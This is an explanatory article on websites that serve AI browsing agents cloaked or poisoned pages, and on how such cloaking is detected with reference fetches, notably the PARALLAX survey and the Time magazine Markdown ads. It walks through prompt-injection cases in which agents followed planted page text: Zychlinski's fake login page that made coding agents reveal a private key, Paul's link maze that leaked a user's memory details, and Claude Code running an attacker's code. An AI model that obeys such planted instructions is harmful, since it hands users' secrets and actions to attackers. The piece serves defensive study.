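# Defending web-browsing AI agents against cloaked and poisoned pages

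## How a website can show an AI agent a different page

A web-browsing AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to open web pages for a person and report or act on them, for instance by filling in a form or running a command. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do this when a question calls for current information, and coding assistants do it when they need a manual. People who rely on such an agent assume it gets the same page they would get at that address. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that people rarely state this assumption and that a website can break it without the user noticing.

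A website's operator can make the server's reply depend on anything a request reveals about the client. In agent-targeted cloaking, the operator serves an AI agent different content from what a person's browser gets at the same address. The difference may be an advertisement, a false claim or an instruction that the user never sees. Defenders can intervene at several points between the user's question and the agent's answer.

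### One request, from question to answer

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes how the company's Claude models fetch a web page, for example when a user asks for a summary of an article. The model first produces a fetch request for an address that has already appeared in the conversation, and Anthropic's servers then retrieve the page.

The request carries headers, which are short labelled lines about the client and what it is requesting. The client names its own software in the User-Agent header. OpenAI publishes the User-Agent strings its services send. When ChatGPT opens a page because a user asked something, the string contains "ChatGPT-User". OpenAI also publishes the network addresses those visits come from. The Accept header lists the formats the client requests.

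Site owners have developed some conventions for automated visitors. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that its owner asks crawlers not to visit, but crawlers can ignore it, and OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to visits a user starts. The newer llms.txt file is a guide to the site written for language models. Some sites also keep Markdown versions of their pages, which are plain text with light formatting marks and no design or scripts, so a model can read them with less computation.

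The server's software then chooses a reply, which can depend heavily on the User-Agent alone. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) repeatedly requested one health article from Time magazine's site from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent. The site returned the full page, 303 kilobytes of HTML, to requests labeled as Chrome, Safari or Google's search crawler. It returned 13 kilobytes of Markdown to requests labeled as ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OpenAI's search crawler, and refused those labeled as ChatGPT-User with error code 406. None of the requests came from an AI company's own network, so the test shows only the effect of the name, and a site that checks addresses might treat the real ChatGPT fetcher differently.

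The model receives a converted version of the page, which can differ from what a person sees. Anthropic's tool extracts the text, cuts it off at a limit the developer can set, and places it in the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its response. A 10-kilobyte page takes up about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The tool does not run JavaScript, the scripts many sites use to assemble a page in the browser, so the model doesn't receive content that only a script would load. The tool described in protoLabs AI's *Web Fetch (web_fetch)* converts HTML to Markdown and gives it to a model along with a question about what to extract. Other agents work from screenshots or from the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. Each conversion loses some information. For example, plain text doesn't preserve color, so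 a sentence written in white on a white background looks like any other sentence unless the tool removed it first.

If the server returns an error, the tool passes the model a code meaning that the page was not accessible, but if it returns a different page with a normal success code, the model gets no signal that the page is different. The model then writes its answer, which is all the user reads.

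### What gives an agent away

Chen and colleagues sort the signals a site can use into four classes. The agent's declared name is the easiest to read, and the major AI companies supply it so that sites can decide whether to let their agents in.

The network address is harder to disguise. Many agents run in cloud data centres, while most people browse from home or office connections, so the address can help a site tell them apart. The site can also check published address lists. A request that names ChatGPT-User is very probably genuine if it comes from one of OpenAI's listed addresses, and probably an imitation if it comes from anywhere else.

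A client also has a fingerprint, a set of technical traits that show what kind of client it is. Some are visible in the opening handshake of an encrypted connection, before the server has sent any page, and others only once the page runs a script. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, lists several of the latter. Automation frameworks often leave a browser property set to a value that indicates automated control, browser extensions are detectable from the files they load, and a browser without a real screen may report odd dimensions or fonts. Agents may also be recognisable by their behaviour over time, such as filling in a form instantly, moving the mouse in straight synthetic paths or loading a page's parts in perfect sequence.

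An agent that stops declaring its name hides only one of the four signals. Avoiding identification is harder for an agent than for a person trying to avoid tracking, because people's browsers vary enormously while copies of one agent look alike. JFrog, the software-security company that employs Zychlinski, treats this uniformity as central to the problem in its account of his work, *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents*. In *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind taxonomy of attacks, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues warn that requiring agents to disclose their identity would also help attackers tailor pages to them.

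The attack can work even if the server fails to recognize some agents. In Zychlinski's scheme, the server shows the harmless page to any visitor it cannot classify. The attacker loses one victim for each missed agent, but a person mistaken for an agent would see the malicious page and might report it. A careful attacker will therefore serve that page only when strong signals indicate an agent.

### Why text on a page can work as an order

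Prompt injection is text in a page that a model treats as an instruction even though the user did not give it. Models are vulnerable to it because the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched page all reach them as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow instructions in some parts and treat others only as information. This training makes the right behaviour likely but not certain, and nothing else in the model prevents text in the page from steering its output.

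The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes researchers who call the underlying mechanism "role confusion". They say the boundary between roles inside a model is a matter of degree, and a change that people would barely notice can completely change which role the model attributes a passage to. They expect defenders to keep blocking injection attacks one by one as new ones appear, until models can distinguish roles properly.

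Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages, in which instructions planted in the HTML altered 15 to 29 per cent of summaries, depending on the model. Even at these rates, an attack could succeed many times, because a website can receive thousands of visits.

Poisoned content is page content made to mislead or redirect an AI reader. It doesn't have to contain an instruction, because a false statement in ordinary prose does damage if the model repeats it as fact.

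### Six kinds of different treatment

Chen and colleagues distinguish six ways a website can treat an AI agent differently. They use "cloaking" only for the five that change the content, and classify the sixth, refusal, separately.

| Form | What the agent gets | Can the agent notice? | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An error, a block page, a challenge or no reply | Yes | Protection from heavy traffic; a charge for access; doubt about a claimed identity |
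| Shortened page | Part of the browser's page | No | A lighter version for anything that is not a browser |
| Substituted page | Different text, items, prices or language | No | Regional versions; decoys against unwanted scraping |
| Added text | The browser's page plus more | No | Extra information for machine readers |
| Pre-rendered page | A finished page where a browser gets scripts that build one | No | The client does not run scripts |
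| Text addressed to the model | Notes, instructions or advertising for AI readers | No | Documentation for coding agents |

The third column needs explaining. A model can read a paragraph that begins by addressing AI assistants, but it cannot tell from that one copy of the page whether people get the paragraph too. It also cannot tell whether people get a longer version of the page, because a shortened page may look complete to a reader who has never seen the rest.

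Pre-rendering is the most clearly benign way to serve different content, because without it many fetchers would receive an empty shell. A site that refuses an agent is usually protecting its own interests. Chen and colleagues measured 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 and found refusal far more common than altered content. The form of the other changes says very little about whether they are benign. Extra text, for example, could be a product's dimensions or a lie about its safety record.

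The Markdown copy of Time's health article carried no advertising. But in the Markdown copy of Time's list of the best inventions of 2025, Schmalbach found a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, written in the bank's marketing language and labelled as sponsored. None of it appeared on the page that people see. The Register reproduced the finding, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.

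Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports Time's commercial reasons for serving Markdown copies of its pages to AI agents. AI systems can read these copies more easily, so Time hopes to appear in more of their answers. The advertisements also earn some money from bot traffic, which exceeds human traffic on most days. Jonah Goodhart, who runs Mobian, the advertising company behind the pages, told Digiday, "Maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human". Rob Derow of the consultancy BCG saw a risk that AI companies will come to treat such pages as cloaking and penalise them.

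Under the definition above, they are already cloaking, even with an honest label. The model receives the label, but the person who asked which bank to use will see it only if the model repeats it.

### A deception without a witness

Websites cloaked pages long before AI agents existed. Two decades ago, researchers described sites that cheated search engines by giving the search crawler a page designed to rank well and giving people a different one. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords, also use cloaking. They show security scanners a harmless page and show the fake login form to the intended victim.

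In both cases, a person eventually sees the deceptive page or the mismatch. A searcher who clicked through could see that the page was not what the search result had promised. A phishing victim may be fooled, but can still question the forged page, photograph it and report it. Chen and colleagues observe that no person sees the page when an agent is browsing, because the agent reads it and the user receives only the answer.

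Opening the page to check the agent's work is of limited help, because the site sends the user's browser the version meant for people. If the agent repeated a false claim from its own version, the user will not find the claim on the page and may well conclude that the model made it up. If the agent did something harmful and then summarised the genuine page, the summary will match what the user sees.

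Cloaking differs from the older trick of hiding text, in tiny type or in a code comment, on a page that everyone receives. JFrog notes that a scan of the ordinary page can still find this hidden text. When the server sends agents a separate version, the ordinary page is clean, and the agent has no other version to compare with the one it received.

### The documentation page that asked for a key

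Zychlinski tested the idea on a small internal website in 2025. The site showed ordinary visitors a page of API documentation, which tells programmers how to connect their software to someone else's. When a script on the server recognised an agent, it served a different page that required the agent to authenticate itself by supplying the value of a particular environment variable, a setting stored on the user's computer. In this case, the variable held a private key. The page included the command that would display the key, which Zychlinski concedes made the demand look more dubious. In the design he describes, the server provides the real documentation once it has the key, so the user gets the help they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything.

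The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Zychlinski ran it with three models: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded in all cases.

That result shows that the attack can work, but little more. Zychlinski doesn't say how many trials "all cases" covers, so nobody can derive a success rate from it. The experiment also had no comparison in which every visitor got the demand, so it doesn't show how much cloaking contributed. Presumably the models would have complied just as readily with a page that everyone could see. Cloaking hides the demand from others, so a colleague who opens the link or a scanner that checks it finds ordinary documentation.

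The set-up is small, but two of its features make it instructive. The page's demand looked like a login step, which is routine for programmers' tools, so it needed no invisible text or order to disregard earlier instructions. The agent also ran on the user's own machine, where it could both read the key and send it out. If it had lacked either ability, the same page could still have fooled the model but could not have stolen the key.

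Zychlinski's paper is the only work Franklin and colleagues cite for the category they call "dynamic cloaking". Their taxonomy sorts traps into six classes by which part of an agent's operation they target. Dynamic cloaking belongs to the first class, content injection, which exploits the gap between what machines parse and what people see. Zychlinski's experiment supports their claim that a site can detect agents and serve them traps, but it doesn't show how many sites do.

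Their description also combines two mechanisms that a defender should distinguish. A script can add the trap while the page loads in the client, in which case a fetcher that doesn't run scripts will never receive it. The server can also choose which page to send, as in Zychlinski's test, and this exposes every kind of client.

### What the attacker holds, and what the user can lose

In Zychlinski's threat model, the attacker controls a web server, can run any logic on it, and knows which traits distinguish agents from people. That knowledge can be general, such as the marks of common automation frameworks, or specific to one commercial product. The attacker does not have to break into the user's computer or tamper with the model. They only have to wait for the agent to visit the site, which may happen because the user named it or because a search led the agent there.

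An ordinary page request does not include the user's question or list the agent's tools, so the attacker must guess both. Someone who can only post a comment or review on another company's site can poison that page for everyone but cannot cloak it, because only whoever runs the server or a delivery network in front of it can choose which reply to send. Franklin and colleagues mention companies seeking covert endorsements, criminals seeking private data and states spreading misinformation as possible attackers.

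A cloaked page can cause three kinds of harm, which differ in what the agent has to do for the attack to work. A false answer requires the least, because the agent only has to read the page and report what it says. The security firm SPLX demonstrated this by serving a defamatory biography only to AI fetchers. If the agent saves what it read to long-term memory, the falsehood can also affect later answers.

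An agent needs tools to take a harmful action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on its user's computer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got it to run an attacker's code up to 80 per cent of the time after asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was working as designed.

An agent can leak a secret only if it has access to private information and a way to send it out. Fetching a page can be enough to send it, because the server receives the address the agent requests, and an address can carry information. In July 2026, Paul exploited this in the ordinary Claude chat assistant, which keeps a summary of past conversations and can search them (*The Memory Heist*, 2026). Anthropic had barred Claude from composing its own addresses, but Claude could still follow links in pages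 it had already fetched. Paul's site gave it a maze of links, and the order in which Claude followed them spelled out the user's details.

Paul's pretext was similar to Zychlinski's. The site claimed that an AI assistant had to authenticate itself, this time with its user's name. Willison (2026) adds in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed the trap only to clients whose User-Agent contained Claude-User, which made it harder to spot. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer while the conversation on the screen looked normal. Anthropic has since stopped the assistant from following links found inside fetched pages.

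## Comparing the agent's copy with a browser's copy

An agent that fetches a page once cannot detect whether the site serves people a different version. The agent's operator therefore requests the page twice, once as the agent and once as an ordinary browser (the reference fetch), and compares the copies. The comparison produces a score for how much the copies differ and, more usefully, the passages that appear only in the agent's copy.

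Even two visits by the same browser a minute apart often produce different text, because advertisements rotate, timestamps advance and news sites swap headlines. A detector has to allow for this page churn before it can attribute a difference to the visitor's identity. Researchers have worked on this problem for two decades, at first to protect search engines.

### Early detectors

Wu and Davison, in *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005), downloaded 250,000 pages four times each, twice identifying as Google's crawler and twice as a browser. They flagged a page if a crawler copy and a browser copy differed by more words than the two crawler copies did. This rule flagged 23,475 pages, but hand-checked samples suggested that only about a third of them treated the crawler differently. Requiring a gap of more than 40 words helped, but about 42 per cent of the flags were still false and a third of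 the cloaked pages were missed.

They did better on 47,170 pages that ranked high for popular searches. This time they used all four copies and counted only words that appeared in both copies of one kind and neither copy of the other, which rotating advertisements seldom cause. With a cut-off of eight such words, they estimated that 90 per cent of the flagged pages were cloaked and that the rule caught 88 per cent of all cloaked pages.

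That accuracy required downloading each page four times. Wu and Davison later proposed a two-step method in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, in which a filter first picks out pages likely to be cloaked and a trained classifier then decides whether they are.

Even a correct flag did not establish the site's intent. Wu and Davison inspected 100 of the flagged pages from popular searches and judged 33 manipulative and 35 acceptable, but could not decide about the other 32.

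For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs, sold on underground forums for $167 to $13,188, and studied how they worked. They then built a detector that visited each address three times with each of eleven kinds of client, ranging from a simple script that identified itself as Google's crawler to Chrome on a phone connected through a mobile network. They compared text, page structure, redirects, screenshots and the subjects of the pictures. To account for pages that change from one visit to the next, they also divided the differences between clients by the differences among a single client's three visits.

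Their classifier reached 95.5 per cent accuracy, with 0.9 per cent false positives, on 94,946 labelled addresses. The harmless examples came from popular websites and the cloaked ones from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. These differences beyond cloaking probably made the two groups easier to tell apart. The researchers then ran the detector on 135,577 search results and advertisements in fields that attract fraud, such as weight-loss products. It found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7 per cent of the search results and 4.9 per cent of the advertisements.

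### How PARALLAX separates treatment from churn

Chen and colleagues adapted the comparison to AI agents in a system called PARALLAX, which produced the October 2026 measurements of popular sites. PARALLAX sends eighteen requests for each page, at least two seconds apart. Fifteen carry different client names. Eight of those names belong to AI services, and the rest are controls such as Firefox, Google's crawler and an invented research bot.

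The remaining three requests are reference fetches sent with Chrome's User-Agent. The first request in the series provides the opening copy, the last provides the closing copy, and one at a random point in between provides the control copy. If any of the three fails, PARALLAX discards the page. In the main survey, all eighteen requests came from the same campus network and imitated Chrome's encrypted handshake. Almost nothing varied except the User-Agent, so it was the most likely explanation for any consistent difference.

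The software then reduces each copy to its main text, whether it arrived as HTML or Markdown, so that a change of format alone doesn't count. It cuts the text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words. "The cat sat on the mat" contains two, one starting at "the" and one at "cat". The difference between two copies is their Jaccard dissimilarity:

d(X, Y) = 1 − (shingles found in both copies ÷ shingles found in either copy)

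Identical texts score 0, and texts with no shingle in common score 1. Changing one word in the middle of a 104-word text alters five of its 100 shingles. If no shingle repeats, the two copies share 95 of their 105 distinct shingles, so the score is 10/105, or about 0.095.

Next comes the subtraction of churn. Chen and colleagues call the result displacement:

displacement = min[d(opening, agent), d(closing, agent)] − d(opening, closing)

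Suppose the opening and closing browser copies differ from each other by 0.04, and the agent's copy differs from the opening copy by 0.13 and from the closing copy by 0.12. Subtracting 0.04 from the smaller distance, 0.12, gives a displacement of 0.08. This is above the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page. Using the smaller distance guards against a false alarm when a site changes during the test. If a newspaper replaces its lead story halfway through, an agent's copy from after the change will resemble the closing copy, and PARALLAX uses the distance from that copy.

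The control copy shows how large a displacement can arise by chance, because it comes from a browser and any displacement it has must be noise. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds so that the control copy would trigger a flag on no more than 1 per cent of sites. They fitted the thresholds on half the sites and applied them to the other half, so that the false-alarm rate was not measured on the sites used for fitting. They also set a minimum of 0.05 for the displacement threshold, which was the value used in the main survey.

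Displacement detects small additions poorly. A twelve-word instruction inserted into a 1,000-word article moves the score by only about 0.02, and an instruction hidden in the page's code does not enter the main text. PARALLAX therefore counts added text separately. It counts the words in sentences of the agent's copy that appear in neither the opening nor the closing browser copy, then subtracts the number of words that those two browser copies typically add to each other. This count includes hidden text, such as code comments, image descriptions and invisible characters. The threshold ranged from 8 words on stable pages to 16 on volatile ones. A "word" here is one of the small units into which the software splits text.

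### How accurate the comparison is

To test the system, Chen and colleagues built 1,480 pages from 40 real articles and added changes that appeared only in response to requests that used an AI agent's name. Some pages lost a tenth of their text, half of it, or everything after the opening paragraph. Others had digits, a paragraph or the whole article replaced, or gained 12 to 300 words of visible or hidden text. Each page also had a rotating headline and a timestamp, so some of its content changed between visits.

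PARALLAX found 97 per cent of the planted changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. The researchers then made several simplified versions of the method and set new thresholds for each. The middle column below shows the share of real sites on which a browser's own copy triggered a false flag.

| Version | False flags on real sites | Planted changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.9% | 97% |
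| One reference fetch instead of two | 0.7% | 77% |
| No subtraction of churn | 1.0% | 77% |
| Displacement only | 0.3% | 25% |
| Added text only | 0.7% | 89% |
| Any difference in text counts | 7.2% | 100% |

The last row shows why a naive comparison is useless as evidence of cloaking. It flagged 7.2 per cent of sites when a browser was compared with itself and 7.7 to 8.9 per cent when an AI name was compared with a browser, so nearly all of the apparent cloaking was churn. The two rows at 77 per cent show that when an operator economises, keeping false alarms rare requires higher thresholds, which miss more real changes.

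The 97 per cent detection rate is an average over changes that the researchers chose. The rate was lowest for small cuts, at 42 per cent. A lie can be as small as one altered figure, which in a 1,000-word article moves the dissimilarity by about 0.01, far below the threshold. The count of added text may also miss this change, because PARALLAX ignores a sentence if most of its three-word sequences occur in a browser copy.

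### What popular sites changed for AI names

Of the 4,705 sites in the main survey, 3.2 to 4.6 per cent altered their content for clients using an AI name, depending on the name. The invented research bot got altered content on 2.9 per cent of sites and Firefox on 1.3 per cent. Most of the alteration therefore had nothing to do with AI. Many sites send something shorter or different to any client that isn't a browser. The alteration specific to AI names was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and some of that was pre-rendering.

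When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again four or five days later, 90 per cent of the alterations for AI names recurred, but only 5 of the 41 pages that the control copy had flagged by chance were flagged again. Repeating a test after a few days is therefore an easy way to remove false alarms, at least for sites that behave consistently over that time.

Only four sites sent AI clients text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the browser's copy. Two of them served documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers to the start of its manuals. The fourth was a large news publisher whose pages for AI clients carried a bank's advertising. Automatic screening found only one of the four. The researchers found the other three by reading the passages that only agents received.

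Three more sites tried to steer models through the Markdown versions of their pages, which they send to clients that request that format. Two included a statement that the page overrides anything the model learned in training. The third, a company's site, included instructions for AI assistants on how to describe the company and which product categories not to put it in.

A flag is better used to select passages for closer inspection than to make an agent refuse a page automatically. On 4,705 sites, a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent means about 42 false flags, compared with four sites that had text of the kind a defender most wants to find. Other sites are flagged because they alter pages for ordinary technical reasons. An agent that refused every flagged page would therefore lose many harmless pages for each advertisement or instruction it avoided.

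The small number of cases also does not show that the attack is rare where it matters. The survey covered popular sites, whose owners have reputations to lose, and would not have included a site that a criminal set up to catch agents.

### How altered pages changed the answers

A difference in text may not affect what the user learns. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the agent's copy and the browser copies of 331 altered pages to six openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offers. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

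Churn affected this comparison too, since up to 25 per cent of answers differed materially even when both copies came from a browser. After subtracting that background rate, the share of answers that changed was 61 to 78 percentage points for shortened pages, 31 to 60 for substituted pages, and 83 to 100 when the site refused the agent and the model answered from an error page. A second judge, from a different company, agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the comparisons.

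Using bigger models did not solve the problem, as expected, since a model cannot recover a paragraph it never received. The experiment measured whether answers differed, not whether they were false. An answer based on a shortened page may be accurate but omit a warning the user needed.

### Time's pages for machines

The news publisher in the survey matches Time magazine, whose Markdown pages for AI agents carried ads for Ally Bank. This is the best-documented example of a reputable site cloaking pages for agents, and it also shows how easily a comparison of the agent's and browser's copies can go wrong.

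Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, spoke openly about the separate pages at an industry event in June 2026, saying that people visit the familiar site while "bots go to a markdown page" (Ponsford, 2026, *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue*). The advertisements for agents began on 28 July and went to the roughly 70 agents that Time lets in, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). Digiday reported that Mobian writes each advertisement from the client's brief and later asks AI search engines the questions the advertisement answers, to measure how the brand fares.

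Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same addresses under many client names and compared the responses. Requests sent as Chrome or as Google's or Bing's crawler returned the ordinary HTML page. Requests under every client name belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity returned Markdown, with an advertisement on about a quarter of the pages. Requests sent as Meta's crawler or as Common Crawl, which archives the web, returned an error.

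In Lane's first test, Time's site had returned error 406 to requests labelled as ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and OpenAI's training crawler, and Lane built a theory about Time's strategy on those refusals. Lane had sent the requests with curl, a command-line tool. When Lane sent the same names from a Python program, all three received Markdown and advertisements. Lane ruled out the headers and concluded that the site's protection software had rejected curl's encrypted handshake because it looked wrong for the bots named in the requests. Two days later, Schmalbach published the same error code for ChatGPT-User as a choice by Time, but the handshake was probably the cause there too. The survey supports Lane's explanation, because all eight AI names received the publisher's page for agents when sent with Chrome's handshake. Lane recommends repeating any such test with a second, unrelated client.

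On the pages that carried one of these advertisements, Lane found that it made up 41 to 70 per cent of the bytes and sat between the headline and the article. Its headings were questions a customer might ask a chatbot, such as which online banks charge no cash-machine fees, and each answer named the advertiser first. Comparing the two copies easily catches additions this large. If half of the words in the agent's copy are advertising and the rest match the browser's page, the dissimilarity is about 0.5, ten times the threshold.

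The companies disagree about whether the practice is deceptive. Perplexity said it was. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the company had stopped the advertisements from influencing its search index and warned publishers that such "markdown ads" could lower their trust score. Perplexity did not explain how it defined deception or how the blocking worked. According to The Media Copilot, Howard replied that the format was "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. Time showed Perplexity the two versions side by side and did not change its position. Mobian's Goodhart argued that a model gets current facts approved by the brand and can use or ignore them.

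Time's best argument is that it labels each advertisement at the top, which no rule requires. But many AI search systems split pages into chunks and retrieve only the chunks that match a question. Lane points out that a chunk from the middle of a long advertisement contains the bank's claims and Time's web address, but not the label. Oasy, a Dutch start-up that also serves sponsored text only to bots, avoids this problem by keeping each message and its disclosure in one chunk, according to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). Oasy's co-founder considers the AI company responsible if its system then leaves the label out of its answer.

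A reference fetch helps with this weakness. An agent that knows a passage was missing from the browser's copy can tell the user or leave the passage out, even if the label was lost.

### Where the comparison fails

The comparison works only if the site mistakes the reference fetch for a human visitor. If an attacker recognises both requests as part of a check and sends the poisoned page to both, the copies match and the check raises no flag. Attackers have long been identifying checkers. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes spammers who showed harmless content to anyone who hadn't clicked on a search result, because investigators tended to open addresses directly.

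The ten cloaking programs that Invernizzi and colleagues analysed had more tools. One list held 54,166 network addresses of search engines' crawlers. Another covered more than 50 million addresses belonging to security firms, universities, cloud providers and others. Two of the programs showed their real content to each address only once in 24 hours, so a second visit from the same address within that time would not see it. The address lists would make it easy to spot an AI company that sends its reference fetches from a cloud data centre. If the company instead sends them from the agent's own address a few seconds after the agent's visit, the two requests together reveal the check.

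In Zychlinski's scheme, the server sends the harmless page to any visitor it cannot classify, so a reasonably convincing browser would get that page and expose the difference from the agent's copy. An attacker who avoids this by sending both clients the harmless page has given up the attack. The comparison fails when an attacker is confident enough to send both the poisoned page, because the two copies would then match.

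PARALLAX uses the same address and handshake for its agent and browser requests, so it can detect only cloaking that depends on the name the visitor gives. A site that looks for signs of browser automation, as Zychlinski's did, would treat all eighteen requests alike. Chen and colleagues fetched some pages with different clients and from other networks, but they didn't compare text across types of client, because running a page's scripts changes the page, whatever name the visitor gives.

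Verified fetchers, the AI companies' own page-fetching services, pose another difficulty because outside researchers cannot impersonate them. A site can confirm a fetcher's identity by network address or signature, so it could reserve its altered page for the real ChatGPT or Claude and show every imitator the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 326 addresses, mainly to learn which sites would let it in, and they treat their figures for altered content as a lower bound. Only the AI companies can run the full comparison under their own identities.

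Text comparison also misses changes that don't affect the text, such as a different photograph, a link with the same wording but a new destination, or a price drawn inside an image. Invernizzi and colleagues also compared screenshots and page structure, which catches some of these changes but requires running a full browser for every copy.

Logged-in pages are even harder to compare. A reference fetch without the user's login gets the login form, and a fetch with the login uses the same account as the agent, so the site can link the two. Subtracting churn doesn't remove personalisation, because a site that quotes different prices to different customers does so on every visit. PARALLAX avoids the problem by skipping login pages and shopping carts, which are among the places where a deceived agent could do the most damage.

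One way around this is to take the reference copy from a real person's browser. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested this because the attacker must show victims the real page, so the defender no longer needs to disguise a crawler as a visitor. They also noted the privacy concerns. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) applies the idea to search cloaking. The system condenses each website's text and layout into fuzzy signatures and learns how those normally vary, so it can compare pages without transferring much data. It caught 97.1 per cent of cloaked pages with 0.3 per cent false positives. For agents, the user's own browser could supply the reference copy, but only if the user opens the page, which people delegate browsing to avoid.

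Comparing copies also takes time and adds requests. The full PARALLAX series takes about a minute per page, mostly because it pauses between requests to avoid overloading the site. A live check needs fewer requests, but the displacement formula still requires one browser copy before the agent's and one after. That triples the number of requests and, with two-second pauses, adds at least four seconds per page. An agent that reads twenty pages to answer a question would make forty extra requests, increasing the load on the sites.

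### Crawlers that choose their disguise

If a single fixed reference browser is easy to recognise, a defender can vary it. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) uses a language model to choose how the browser presents itself to each suspicious address. It targets phishing sites that hide from security scanners.

PhishParrot first visits the address normally and records the domain's registration, the network traffic and the page's structure. It then searches a database of earlier visits for similar sites and picks up to five cases where a disguise worked and up to five where it failed. The model reads these and proposes a browser, a country and a type of connection, such as a home connection in Japan. PhishParrot visits the address again in that disguise and passes the page to an ordinary phishing detector.

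Over 21 days in March 2025, the researchers tested the system on 32,487 suspicious addresses. With one detector, accuracy was 58.9 per cent for a standard scanner in a US data centre and 92.7 per cent for the system. Imitating a plausible user chosen at random reached only 64.4 per cent, because the sites targeted particular victims. The system selected 91 different disguises. With the cheapest model, it averaged about 17 seconds and a fifth of a US cent per address.

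Only part of the method would transfer to agents. Both tasks require choosing a disguise that the site accepts as human, but PhishParrot is designed to find the malicious page, while an agent's defender already has the suspect copy and needs a trustworthy one to compare it with. The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Phishing is plentiful, and the researchers made 33,432 preliminary visits, from which three engineers labelled 1,847 examples. So few cases of agent-targeted cloaking are known that a similar database would be almost empty. PhishParrot also takes seventeen seconds per page, which is too slow for routine browsing, and Nakano and colleagues suggest reserving it for suspicious addresses.

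### Live checks and periodic audits

An operator can compare the two copies when the agent reads a page, or survey many sites on a schedule and record which ones change their content for agents. The two methods detect different sites.

An audit suits a standing practice like Time's, which lasts long enough for eighteen requests, several clients, a repeat visit days later and a person to review the findings. PARALLAX covered 19,678 pages in about two hours on one 16-core computer, because the pauses for thousands of sites can run at the same time. Auditing also suits search indexes. Howard suspects that AI companies store the pages they collect, since Time receives more visits from AI services to some articles than it finds citations of them. That is thin evidence, but if a company does answer from stored pages, the copies have to be compared when the page is stored, because checking when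 a user asks a question is too late.

A site that passes an audit can still serve a poisoned page on the agent's next visit. An attacker can serve clean pages for weeks, poison one obscure page that no auditor samples, or send the altered version to one agent in a hundred. Only a live check examines the copy that the model is about to read. However, its estimate of churn is rougher and it delays every page it checks, so it is best used when an error could do serious harm: before the agent enters a password, runs a command from a manual or recommends a purchase. Audit records could help to choose which sites to check live.

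Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search engines fetch each page twice, once under their own name and once as a browser, and flag any text that appears only in the first copy. For Time's readers, that would have isolated the bank's advertisement without anyone having to decide whether it was deceptive. When the copies differ, the browser's copy is usually better to read because it is the page the user expects. An operator who always prefers the browser's copy doesn't need the agent's copy and could send every request under a browser's name.

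## Hiding or proving the agent's identity

An operator can disguise an agent by sending every request under a browser's name, which removes the signal that sites can read most easily. This protects against sites that would deceive the agent if they recognised it. The operator can instead attach proof of the agent's identity to every request, which helps with sites that turn agents away because they might be impostors. Sites currently turn agents away more often than they deceive them.

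### How often an AI name leads to refusal

In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues found that 17.7 to 27.8 per cent of 4,705 popular sites, depending on the AI name used, refused a client with that name but served the same page to Chrome. Only 5.7 per cent refused the invented research bot, and 0.5 per cent refused Firefox. Sites refused requests falsely labelled as Google's crawler about as often as those using AI names, at 21.6 per cent. This suggests that many sites treat any famous bot name from an unlisted address as a probable forgery.

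Much of this filtering happens before a request reaches the site. Cloudflare and Akamai, whose delivery networks pass traffic between websites and their visitors, serve 49 per cent of the surveyed sites but account for 75 per cent of the refusals. Among sites behind Akamai, 32 per cent refused the unknown bot and 45 per cent refused ChatGPT-User. Among sites behind Cloudflare, only 0.9 per cent refused the unknown bot but 27 per cent refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule aimed at particular names. Sites seldom announce these rules. When fetchers acting on a user's request were refused, 88 per cent of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude the fetcher.

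Sites refuse an agent much less often if it calls itself Chrome. Changing only a simple client's name to Chrome eliminated 61 per cent of refusals on the campus network and 69 per cent on a home connection. Most of the remaining refusals came from sites that reject anything other than a full browser, whatever its name. The name also matters for agents that run a full browser. Of the sites that served a full browser under Chrome's name, 19.3 per cent refused it when it called itself ChatGPT-User.

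### What a disguise changes and what it leaves

Copies of an agent share a fingerprint, and changing the User-Agent does not alter it. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores in two separate studies. A site that has recorded this unusual combination can check later visitors for it.

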